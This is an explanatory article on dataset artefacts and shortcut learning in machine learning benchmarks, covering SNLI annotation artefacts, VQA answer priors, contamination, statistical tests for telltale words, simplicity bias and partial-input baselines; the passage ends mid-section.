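# Models that learn the dataset rather than the task: dataset artefacts and adversarial dataset construction

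## What a benchmark score is meant to show

A dataset artefact is a pattern in a dataset that predicts the right answer because of how people made the data, not because of what the task requires. A machine learning model that relies on such a pattern has learned a shortcut, a rule that works on the benchmark and fails where the artefact is absent. Its test score can then be much higher than its ability at the task warrants. Since the late 2010s, researchers have tried to make datasets that are harder to solve with shortcuts. Some run algorithms that discard the examples a model predicts too easily, and others ask people to write questions that a model gets wrong. Both approaches are called adversarial dataset construction. Researchers disagree about whether it produces better models or fairer tests, and much of the disagreement stems from different views of what a test score means.

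### Items, answer keys and accuracy

A benchmark is a set of questions, called items, and a rule for scoring the answers. The answer key lists the answer that counts as correct for each item. Accuracy, the simplest score, is the share of items on which the model's answer matches the key.

Multiple choice is the simplest case. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a four-option test in 57 subjects. One item, reproduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), is to choose which of four descriptions fits bromine at standard temperature and pressure. The answer key gives B, a red-brown volatile liquid. A model that outputs B gets the point, and random guessing averages 25%. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced the test in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), assembling it from 15,908 questions that students had collected from free online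 sources. For comparison with models' scores, they reported 34.5% for people without special training and estimated expert level at about 89.8%.

In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the best-known NLI dataset, SNLI. Crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) read photo captions and wrote one new sentence per label for each caption. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reprints a typical example. The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The entailment hypothesis is "There are at least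 three people on a loading dock", the neutral one is "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family", and the contradiction is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

In a reading comprehension test, a model answers questions about a passage. For *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), crowd workers wrote questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and highlighted each answer in the text, so the model only has to pick out the right stretch of words. For example, one paragraph describes precipitation as condensed water vapour that falls under gravity, and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity".

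Visual question answering (VQA) pairs a photograph with a question such as "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" The task is meant to require a model to look at the photograph. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot et al., 2016) found that models could often answer questions in the original VQA dataset correctly without looking. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and a program that replied "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" would score 87% on those questions.

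### What the split catches and what it misses

Developers traditionally train a model on one part of a dataset, the training set, adjust it on a small development set, and measure it on a held-out test set. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) calls this split the one simple trick on which machine learning depends. It guards against memorisation. SNLI has 550,152 training pairs, 10,000 development pairs and 10,000 test pairs. Bowman and colleagues tried a simple word-based classifier that got 99.7% of the training pairs right but only 78.2% of the test pairs, so its training accuracy overstated its accuracy on new pairs by more than 21 points.

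The split does nothing about an artefact that both parts share. Take any rule *r* that predicts an answer from an accidental clue, and let *D* be the process that produces the data, including the workers, their instructions and their habits. The rule's expected accuracy is

A(*r*) = P(*r*(*x*) = *y*), for an item *x* with recorded answer *y* drawn from *D*.

If training and test items both come from *D*, the rule has the same expected accuracy on both, and a larger test set only gives a more precise estimate of that accuracy. Bowman and colleagues kept each photo caption from their main source within a single part of SNLI, so a model can't gain by recognising a caption. But about 2,500 workers wrote the hypotheses under the same instructions. If many of them used the word "not" when they needed a false sentence, they did so in all three parts.

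Test data are in-distribution if they were made the same way as the training data, and out-of-distribution if they were made differently. A shortcut that works on in-distribution data can fail on out-of-distribution data, which can sometimes be made from an existing dataset. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) rearranged the VQA questions so that the usual answer to a given type of question, such as "white" for "what color is the", differed between training and test. A model that had learned the usual answers and ignored the photographs would then do badly on the test.

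### From the score to the ability

A test score of 78% on 10,000 sentence pairs describes how a model did on those pairs, but people want it as evidence of a broader ability, such as drawing inferences, reading or reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) borrows a term from social science and calls such an ability a construct, meaning a quantity that nobody can measure directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the construct. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) divide the step from score to ability into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric and a claim. For the benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. Their review of 445 language-model benchmarks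 found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

A benchmark's label can be a poor guide to what the benchmark measures. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as closely as they agreed with each other. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a general ability that raises every score could produce this pattern even if the test items had no faults. Still, the pattern makes a high "reasoning" score weak evidence of reasoning in particular.

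Artefacts threaten the step from score to ability in a more specific way. The argument runs as follows.

1. A score is evidence of an ability only so far as models without that ability would score lower.
2. The making of a dataset tends to leave artefacts, so some rules score well without the ability.
3. Training a model for a high score favours any rule that predicts the answer key, whatever the rule relies on.
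4. In-distribution test items contain the same artefacts as the training items.

Therefore a high in-distribution score does not by itself show that a model can do the task.

Even if the argument holds, a model may have the ability and not use the artefact, and the argument provides no way to tell. The first premise is close to a truism about evidence, and the fourth follows from how people split datasets. The argument therefore depends mainly on the second and third, which are empirical and vary from case to case. An artefact that adds two points of accuracy is a minor problem, but one that adds thirty makes the score nearly uninterpretable.

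Researchers can also disagree about which patterns count as shortcuts. In The Gradient's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* (2019), Benjamin Heinzerling compared models that rely on them to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its handler's involuntary cues. He argued that a model should learn any pattern that serves the purpose of the task, and that only other patterns are shortcuts. A single word can be both a clue and part of a valid inference. In SNLI, "animal" is a clue that a hypothesis is true, partly because workers liked to replace "dog" with something vaguer. But a dog is an animal, and as Gururangan and colleagues point out, a model that never sees such pairs may miss a genuine piece of inference. Heinzerling proposed that researchers treat every new dataset as a public beta and, until they have tested it for clues, claim only "performance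 on dataset X" rather than performance on the task.

### Early versions of the worry

Computer vision researchers studied dataset bias first. In a test called Name That Dataset, *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) trained simple classifiers on 1,000 images from each of twelve image collections then in common use, and had them guess which collection new images came from. The best classifier was right 39% of the time, against 8% by chance. On cropped pictures of cars from five collections, accuracy was 61%, against 20% by chance. Caltech-101 tended to show cars from the side, while ImageNet tended to show racing cars.

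In their second experiment, Torralba and Efros trained car classifiers on one collection at a time and tested them on six. Average precision, which measures how reliably a classifier ranks pictures with cars above pictures without, averaged 53.4% on the collection used for training and 27.5% on the others. For the classifier trained on Caltech-101, it fell from 96.9% to 26.7%. They concluded that datasets meant to represent the visual world had become "closed worlds unto themselves". However, a classifier trained to find people in ImageNet scored 20.7% on ImageNet and averaged 33.9% on the other collections, largely because two of them had much easier pictures. A gap between scores on two test sets can therefore reflect both shortcuts and differences in difficulty, and a single pair of scores cannot separate them.

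In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the game of guessing which dataset an image came from, using three huge web collections that should have been more varied. A modern network identified the source of 84.7% of new images, against 33.3% by chance. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, traced much of this accuracy to image size rather than content. The collections store photographs at different resolutions, and resizing them all to one format leaves faint traces in the pixels. Networks given only the difference between each image and its resized version still reached 88% to 89%. When Saleknia and Sabokrou sorted the images into three groups by content, without using the source labels, the groups matched the sources only 46.95% of the time. That figure probably understates the real differences in content, since a simple classifier trained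 with the labels reached 66.91% on the same kind of content features.

For language, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) noted in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* that models at human level on benchmarks did considerably worse on out-of-distribution items. They asked whether large models had "learned to solve a dataset rather than the underlying task". As a possible remedy, they investigated AFLite, an algorithm proposed shortly before, which repeatedly removes the items that simple classifiers predict most reliably.

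### Leaked items and wrong keys

Two other faults can make a score misleading, and people often confuse them with artefacts. One is contamination, where test items, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes several routes: related samples can end up in both the training and test sets, near-duplicates can escape a search for identical text, and developers can learn about a test set by querying it repeatedly. Leaks are more likely when a benchmark draws on older ones, as 42.6% of those reviewed by Bean and colleagues did. Checking for contamination has become laborious. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and overlap in meaning.

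The other fault is that the answer key can be wrong. Bowman and colleagues had four more people label each pair in a tenth of SNLI. The majority label differed from the original writer's on 6.8% of these pairs, and another 2% had no majority label. The relabelling covered every development and test pair but left out most training pairs. In a sample of 192 SQuAD questions, Rajpurkar and colleagues judged 6.1% to be ambiguous or to have an answer they disputed.

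A fresh batch of items, made by the same recipe, helps to tell the faults apart. A model that had memorised leaked items loses its advantage on the new batch, while a model that uses an artefact keeps its advantage because the recipe reproduces the artefact. Wrong answer keys also persist, but marking the items again can correct them, and it does not remove an artefact. Gururangan and colleagues stress that artefacts do not make any single item incorrect. "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" really does contradict its premise, but too many of the false sentences look like it.

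### From fine-tuned to prompted models

The third premise of the argument, about training, closely fitted the models of 2018. The NLI systems that Gururangan and colleagues examined had all learned from the benchmark's training set, which contained hundreds of thousands of examples from the same workers who wrote the test. Developers trained the next generation of models on large amounts of general text first, then fine-tuned them by training them further on the benchmark's training set. Both generations could therefore learn the artefacts in that set.

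Developers now mostly test models by prompting. The model gets an instruction and the item, with no worked examples (zero-shot) or a handful (few-shot), and its parameters do not change. The paper that introduced GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), listed a lower risk of learning an overly narrow set of data as one advantage of this approach. Hendrycks and colleagues went further the same year, arguing that a benchmark with no training set could remove the possibility of models scoring well by using "spurious cues". *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) likewise said that fine-tuning let models exploit accidental correlations. MMLU, with five worked examples and four answer options, remains a standard test, and *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) uses results from 4,272 models tested on it in that form.

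Prompting a model without training it on the dataset removes the most direct way to learn the dataset's artefacts. A model that has never seen SNLI's training pairs cannot have learned from them how often "not" goes with a false hypothesis. But the artefacts are still in the test items, and a model can exploit them using what it learned elsewhere. For example, a model asked the colour of a banana in a photograph can use general knowledge to answer "yellow" without using the image, and will nearly always be right. A model trained on many exams may have learned how wrong options tend to differ from right ones. A model may also have been trained on similar datasets, whose writers had similar habits.

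Hendrycks and colleagues' results show how much that last route might matter. UnifiedQA, a model fine-tuned on other question-answering datasets but never on MMLU, scored 48.9%. GPT-3, with roughly sixteen times as many parameters, scored 43.9%. Current models passed both scores long ago, but the comparison is still useful. Fine-tuning on other datasets helped UnifiedQA, and the scores cannot show whether it had gained knowledge or only familiarity with how people write questions.

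Even the worked examples in a prompt can carry an artefact. In a task from *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the prompt gave a few examples of bets, and in every one a bet with a positive expected value had also paid off. Small models answered the real items roughly at random, while larger models learned the coincidence and consistently gave wrong answers on items where the outcome did not match the expected value.

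The way a benchmark is built still affects which models do well on it. Desai and colleagues prompted all their models zero-shot and found that, among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. But most of that effect came from benchmarks on which another language model marks the answers. The rankings separated multiple-choice tests from free-answer tests marked by exact match much less clearly, so the result is weaker evidence about clues in multiple-choice options than the two coefficients suggest.

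## How datasets come to contain clues, and why models learn them

Many of SNLI's artefacts seem to come from how its workers wrote their sentences. For each photo caption, a worker had to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that workers used routines that let them do this quickly. For the true sentence, they made the caption vaguer or cut words from it. For the one that might be true, they added a motive or a detail that the caption left open. For the false one, they added a negation or replaced the activity with an incompatible one, such as sleeping.

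The instructions may have encouraged these routines. They included an example for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field." The true sentence was "There are animals outdoors", the undecided one was "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", and the false one was "The pets are sitting on a couch." In the finished dataset, "animal" and "outdoors" are among the strongest signs of a true hypothesis, and phrases that state a purpose, like "to catch a stick", are a sign of an undecided one. But Gururangan and colleagues didn't rerun the task with a different example, and people describing photographs might have used "outdoors" anyway.

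### Telltale words and lengths

To find the telltale words, Gururangan and colleagues measured how strongly each word went with each label, using pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

The top of the fraction is how often the word and the label occur together, and the bottom is how often they would if they were unrelated. PMI is zero when they are unrelated and positive when they occur together more often than expected by chance. They added 100 to every count to keep very rare words from topping the list.

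Generic words such as "instrument" and "animal" signalled a true hypothesis, as did vague quantities such as "some" and "at least". Modifiers and superlatives such as "tall", "sad" and "favorite" signalled an undecided one, as did "because". "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" signalled a false one. So did "cat", probably because so many captions were about dogs. None of these words was common enough to raise a score by much on its own, so the clues come from many small habits.

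A hypothesis's length was also a clue to its label. The median undecided hypothesis had nine words, while 60% of the true ones had seven or fewer. About half of all hypotheses with at least twelve words were undecided, and about half of those with five or fewer were true. Another clue came from writing true hypotheses by cutting words from the premise. Of the true hypotheses, 8.8% used only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

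Together, these clues let a model label many pairs correctly without the premise. Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that looks at single words and pairs of neighbouring words, on the hypotheses alone. This is a partial-input test, in which the model sees only part of each item, and the result is a blind score. The classifier labelled 67.0% of test pairs correctly on SNLI and 53.9% on MultiNLI, a later dataset whose premises come from many kinds of writing. Always guessing the most common label would have scored about 35% on either. Adam Poliak and colleagues found similar clues in several other NLI datasets at the same time.

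A stronger model scores only about two points higher than fastText. In *Dissecting vocabulary biases datasets through statistical testing and automated data augmentation*, Nguyen (2023) fine-tuned ELECTRA-small, a compact pretrained language model, on SNLI. It scored 69.4% with the hypotheses alone and 88.3% with the premises as well. Nguyen also counted labels by main verb. When the verb was "sitting", as in the instructions' couch example, 54.5% of the hypotheses were false, compared with an expected third.

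Gururangan and colleagues then tested how much these clues contributed to the scores of full models, which also see the premise. They split each test set in two, calling a pair Easy if fastText had labelled it correctly from the hypothesis alone and Hard if it had not. They trained three then-leading models on the ordinary training data and scored them on each part.

| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, Easy | SNLI, Hard | MultiNLI, all | MultiNLI, Easy | MultiNLI, Hard |
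|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention Model | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| Enhanced Sequential Inference Model | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| Densely Interactive Inference Network | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

They concluded that the models relied heavily on artefacts. The gaps of 21 to 30 points suggest this, but do not measure that reliance precisely. The Hard part contains every pair on which fastText's clues mislead, and it probably also contains a disproportionate share of mislabelled or difficult pairs, which would lower the score even of a model that ignored the clues. The models still got about 70% of SNLI's Hard pairs right, roughly twice what guessing would give, so they had learned something about comparing the two sentences, though less than a score of 86% implied.

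### Writers, publishers and missing evidence

SNLI had about 2,500 workers. Many later datasets relied on far fewer, so one person's habits could affect a large part of the data. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examines MultiNLI and two multiple-choice datasets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, for which workers wrote the questions. In OpenBookQA, 84 people wrote 5,457 questions, and one person wrote 24% of them.

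Geva and colleagues first gave BERT, an early pretrained language model, each item's text and the identity of its writer. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI, and from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, though the last gain could be chance. They then trained BERT to identify the writer from the text alone. It recognised the most productive CommonsenseQA writers well and the MultiNLI writers poorly.

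Their most informative experiment tested BERT on examples by writers absent from the training data. For OpenBookQA, they held out five groups of five writers, and accuracy on each group was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size. Each group wrote only about 44 to 131 questions, so the individual figures are rough, but all five show a drop. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell for some groups and rose for others.

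Geva and colleagues tested whether writers absent from the training set had simply written harder questions. Taking the most productive writers one at a time, they moved 10% to 30% of each writer's held-out items into the training set, keeping its size fixed. If the items were just hard, this should have made little difference. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA but hardly at all for MultiNLI, which is much larger and whose 380 writers shared the work more evenly. So a random split of OpenBookQA partly measures familiarity with a few people's style. Geva and colleagues recommend that nobody who writes training items should also write test items. Having software write the wrong answers would not remove the problem, because models can still use length to identify them.

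A dataset can contain clues even when its texts weren't written for it. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) audits a popular collection of articles for training fake-news detectors, on which published systems routinely score above 98%. All 21,417 genuine articles come from the news agency Reuters, and the 23,481 fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. A detector can therefore score well by learning to recognise Reuters articles.

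The crudest clue was the subject field, which used two names for genuine articles and six others for fake ones. A classifier that saw only this field made no mistakes. The word "Reuters" appeared in 99.2% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. The test set was also contaminated, with 19% of its articles appearing word for word in the training set.

After Verma set aside the subject field and removed the agency's name and the duplicates, a simple word-based classifier's F1 fell only from 0.994 to 0.981. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms. Also deleting the thousand most informative words lowered the classifier's score only to 0.926. Genuine articles contained "said" and the names of weekdays, and fake ones contained "video", "featured image" and "getty images". Deleting a list of words can't remove house style, because it runs through the whole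 text.

Verma then put different subjects in the training and test sets, which also changed the mix of publications. Average precision fell from 0.9995 to 0.948 for the best word-based classifier. For DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, it fell from 1.000 to an average of 0.861 over five training runs, and even the best run did worse than the word-based classifier. DistilBERT's F1 was above 0.999 on development data with the same subjects as the training set, so that score did not reveal the drop. Here the more capable model did worse on articles from new sources, though this was only one model trained in one standard way.

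Finally, Verma tried the detectors on LIAR, a set of short political claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated. Given one false claim and one true one, they ranked the false claim as more suspect 54% to 57% of the time, against 50% by chance. LIAR's claims average 18 words and the articles average over 400, so the change of format could explain some of the failure. Still, the results give no evidence that the detectors had learned to judge whether a claim was true.

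In fact-checking datasets, the way examples of a single label are made can introduce a clue. A fact-checking model reads a claim and some evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is not enough to tell. Dataset builders often have to create the "not enough" examples themselves. They can leave the evidence blank, attach an unrelated passage, or find a passage on the right subject that leaves the question open. If the evidence is blank, a model can identify the label without reading the claim.

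Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, trained models on versions of SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, that differed only in how the "not enough information" cases were built. Three pretrained models trained on a fixed "no evidence" marker recognised the marker perfectly, but in fifteen training runs they never predicted "not enough information" when the evidence was related but insufficient. The researchers also had two people check 54 such cases by hand. A model trained on the marker got none of them right, gave the correct label an average probability of 1.3%, and usually labelled the claim as supported. Accuracy was 22% after training on unrelated passages and 92% after training on a mixture of all the constructions.

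A blank field is an extreme case, which Qiu and colleagues chose because it was so likely to teach a shortcut. Their result for Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose language model, is more surprising. When they prompted it with no worked examples, it recognised 96% of the 54 cases, partly because it chose "not enough information" too readily. After they fine-tuned it on the version with the marker, it recognised 1%. The model could already do much of the task, and training on a flawed dataset taught it to do something easier instead. This is one model on a small test set, but it shows that a model that scores well when prompted can still learn to rely on a clue when fine-tuned on data that contains one.

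### A statistical definition

A list of suspicious words doesn't define what counts as an artefact. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a strict criterion that in a test of language understanding, no single word should carry any information about the label. Writing *x*ᵢ for the presence of word *i* and *y* for the label, they require p(*y* | *x*ᵢ) to be the same for every label, which in SNLI means one third each. They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem. They argue that a sentence's meaning lies in how its words combine. "Amazing" usually indicates praise in film reviews, but a competent reader knows it can be negated or used sarcastically, and doesn't judge a review by that word alone.

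They also modelled how human habits break the condition. Suppose there are two labels, and a word naturally occurs equally often with each. A writer thinks of items at random but throws away a fraction *r* of those that pair the word with the second label. For every item that survives with the first label, 1 − *r* survive with the second, so the first label's share among items containing the word is

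1 / (1 + (1 − *r*)) = 1 / (2 − *r*).

The share is one half with no bias, and two thirds if the writer discards half of the unwanted pairings. The formula doesn't include the size of the dataset, so collecting more items the same way doesn't change the bias. Recruiting more writers helps only with habits that differ from person to person, not with habits they all picked up from the same instructions.

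To test a real dataset, Gardner and colleagues ask whether a word's share of a label is further above the expected share than chance would explain:

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √( *p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n* )

Here *n* is the number of times the word appears, *p̂* is the share of those appearances with the label in question, and *p*₀ is the expected share. If a word appears in 1,000 hypotheses, 600 of them contradictions, the difference in shares is 0.600 − 0.333 = 0.267 and the denominator is √(0.333 × 0.667 / 1,000) = 0.0149, so *z* is about 17.9. Testing all 28,000 words in SNLI's vocabulary at the usual threshold would produce many false positives, so Gardner and colleagues used a much stricter one, equivalent to a *z* of about 5, which the word in this example still far exceeds.

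Invented counts show how the test differs from PMI (here without the added 100, and with natural logarithms).

| Appearances | Contradictions | Share | PMI | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 60% | 0.59 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 0.59 | 17.9 |
| 100,000 | 35,000 | 35% | 0.05 | 11.2 |

PMI is the same for the first two words, although ten appearances provide almost no evidence. It is close to zero for the word in the last row, whose lean is small but almost certainly real. In SNLI the test picked out many more words than a PMI ranking would, including very ordinary ones. The words "for" and "to" had the highest *z* for undecided hypotheses, and "to" often begins a phrase of purpose.

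These slight associations between words and labels do affect trained models. For each label, Gardner and colleagues took the 50 words with the highest *z* and the 50 with the lowest, and fed them one at a time to a model fine-tuned on SNLI. The model gave the label more probability for the high-*z* words than for the low-*z* words, by 14.7 percentage points for true hypotheses, 7.9 for undecided ones and 12.5 for false ones. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect inside a real sentence may be different.

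A high *z* means that a lean almost certainly exists, but it doesn't measure how large the lean is. For example, guessing "contradiction" whenever the last word in the table appears would be right 35% of the time instead of 33%. In a dataset as big as SNLI, many words could fail the test without doing much harm, so the blind score better measures how much the clues help in total.

### Whether every telltale word is a fault

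Gardner and colleagues' definition is wider than the usual one because it covers patterns that come from the language or the world as well as those that come from how the dataset was made. Some of these patterns look like legitimate evidence. For example, "not" often makes one sentence contradict another, and "amazing" is more common in favourable reviews. Gardner and colleagues allow an exception in a grammar dataset, where the task is to decide whether a phrase belongs with the verb or the noun before it. When the verb is "have", a phrase beginning with "of" almost never belongs with it, so that pair of words is legitimate evidence for the answer.

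They reply that whether to use "amazing" as a clue depends on the purpose. Someone sorting film reviews should use it, but someone testing whether a machine understands how people express opinions has to control for it, because the machine could otherwise score well by counting words. That is hard to dispute for a test, but it doesn't settle what training data should look like.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that a fully balanced dataset is neither attainable nor desirable. In their first example, the training phrases "very good" and "not bad" are labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are labelled negative. Every word appears once with each label, so the data meet Gardner and colleagues' condition that no single word should predict the label. But a model can memorise the pairs, and will then call "not very good" positive because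 it contains "very good". Removing that shortcut means balancing pairs of words as well, and the same argument then applies to longer phrases.

Balancing pairs can also remove what the model is supposed to learn. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two switches is on. The label depends on both switches together, so neither predicts it alone. If every combination of switches had to appear equally often with each label, there would be nothing left to learn. Similarly, a dataset balanced for every combination of words, up to the length of its longest text, contains no signal. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing removes all the shortcuts and keeps the signal.

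Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that a fully balanced dataset would be desirable, even if one exists. Readers rely on defaults, such as that the capital of Brazil is Brasília, although it wasn't before 1960, and that people are usually happy to get a present. Each default has exceptions, so strict balancing would remove it, and a model trained on the result would have nothing to fall back on when the context doesn't provide the answer. Schwartz and Stanovsky do think models should not learn social stereotypes as defaults. Instead of balancing, they would prefer training data with more negation, sarcasm and metaphor, and models that can decline to answer. One model they tried was 99.99% confident that the ambiguous sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what ..." was a positive review.

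The first argument shows that no useful dataset is free of every possible shortcut, but removing the biggest ones may still be worthwhile. Schwartz and Stanovsky agree that partial balancing can help. The second argument is mostly about training data. Balancing a test set doesn't reduce what a model knows, because the model learns nothing from it, but a fully balanced test set could not show whether the model knows the defaults.

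Deleting the items that contain a clue can create a new clue. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if someone removes every contradiction containing "no", the word then appears mostly in true and undecided hypotheses and becomes a clue to those instead.

### Why training picks up the clue

SNLI alone can't explain why models use clues, because nobody controls how easy each of its patterns is to learn. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which they controlled this. In one dataset, every image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph. A 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the image.

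Four standard image networks learned to perfectly sort pictures that were half digit and half photograph. Shah and colleagues then replaced one half at a time with the same half of a randomly chosen picture. The networks did no better than chance when the digits were replaced, but their output barely changed when the photographs were. A network trained on the photographs alone got 95.4% right, so the photographs were not too hard to learn.

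Networks can even rely on an easy feature when a more reliable one is available. In another dataset, each example was a list of numbers. A single cut-off on the first number gave the right class 95% of the time. Each of the other numbers gave the right class every time, but only through a rule with six cut-offs. Networks trained on the whole list scored about 94% to 95% and did not use the more reliable numbers. When Shah and colleagues removed the first number, the same kinds of network reached 100%. Combining several networks did not help, and neither did adversarial training, in which a network also trains on inputs altered slightly to make it fail.

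The reason lies in how training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that set how much each input counts. In a simpler dataset, the easy input is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The hard input is 0 for one class, and for the other it is +1 or −1 equally often. Early in training, every example pushes the easy input's weight in the same direction, while the pushes on the hard input's weight largely cancel. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) explains the result by the steady growth of one weight and the fluctuation of the other. Shah and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer soon makes almost no errors while the weight on the hard input has barely moved. By then, few mistakes are left to correct. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a similar proof that a different simplified model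 learns the shortcut faster early in training.

Newer work qualifies the most extreme finding. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) re-examined the digits and photographs by looking at the highest-ranked components of trained networks, treating them as the most important features. By this measure, the networks do respond to the photographs. A network may therefore learn features that its answers don't reveal, but this is little help to someone who has to rely on those answers.

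Ease is not only a matter of how many cut-offs a rule needs. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated a feature's predictivity, meaning how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it. They generated data from two features and made one more available by scaling it up. An ideal classifier would also make some use of a partly informative shortcut, so they measured bias as the difference:

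shortcut bias = the model's reliance on the shortcut − the ideal classifier's reliance on it

When both features were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more available one. If that feature was scaled up enough, they relied on it more even when it was less predictive. This bias toward the available feature was stronger in deeper networks and small in linear models. Hermann and colleagues showed mathematically that a simplified two-layer network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of availability and a term that rises with predictivity, so a large enough advantage in availability can outweigh a disadvantage in predictivity.

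The same thing happened with more natural pictures. Hermann and colleagues trained a network to classify birds against backgrounds that usually matched the kind of bird. As the background became a better predictor, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell by much more than it would for an ideal classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network rely more on the bird. These experiments use images and artificial data, so they don't prove anything about SNLI. But a word like "nobody" is about as available as a feature of text can be, and more available than whether two sentences conflict.

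More training data sometimes leads a model to replace a shortcut with a better rule. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest description of the labels, made up of a rule and a list of corrections. Suppose, for illustration, that a shortcut is wrong on 5% of items. Recording the corrections takes about 0.29 bits per item, so a perfect rule that takes 1,000 more bits to state gives a shorter total description after about 3,500 items. Kasetty and colleagues found that networks switched features in the predicted order on a partly artificial benchmark. They also warn that more data can lead a model to learn complex cues that are themselves unreliable. Shah and colleagues' networks kept relying on the feature that was 95% accurate despite having enough data to learn the better ones, so real training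 can fall well short of finding the shortest description.

If the shortcut is never wrong in the training data, it leaves no errors to correct, and a model gains nothing by learning the harder rule. In the fake-news collection, for example, all the genuine articles come from Reuters and none of the fake ones do, so, as Verma points out, no amount of training on it can teach a model to distinguish an article's truth from its source.

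## Tests that hide part of the question

An in-distribution score does not show whether a model has learned a clue, so researchers have to look for clues in the dataset itself. The simplest way is the partial-input test, which Gururangan and colleagues used when they trained fastText on SNLI's hypotheses alone. The test is easy to run and works for any task whose items have two or more parts, but researchers can easily misinterpret the results.

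*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) breaks the test into four steps. The researcher chooses which part of the input to keep, cuts every training and test item down to that part, then trains a model from scratch and scores it on these reduced sets. The hidden part is usually the premise in NLI. It is the passage or the question in reading comprehension, the image in visual question answering, and the question in a multiple-choice exam, which leaves only the options.

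The new model is necessary because a model trained on whole items may behave oddly when half of an item is missing. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that it is then unclear whether the model needed the missing half or had never seen such input. With a large language model, researchers often skip the training and put the cut-down items in a prompt. The blind score then measures what the model can already do with the visible part, not what it could learn to do.

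A blind score needs something to compare it with. The usual choice is the majority baseline, the score for always giving the most common label. Write *h* for the visible part of an item and *y* for its label. The majority baseline *M* and the best possible blind score *B* are

*M* = max over *y* of p(*y*)

*B* = Σ over *h* of p(*h*) × [ max over *y* of p(*y* | *h*) ]

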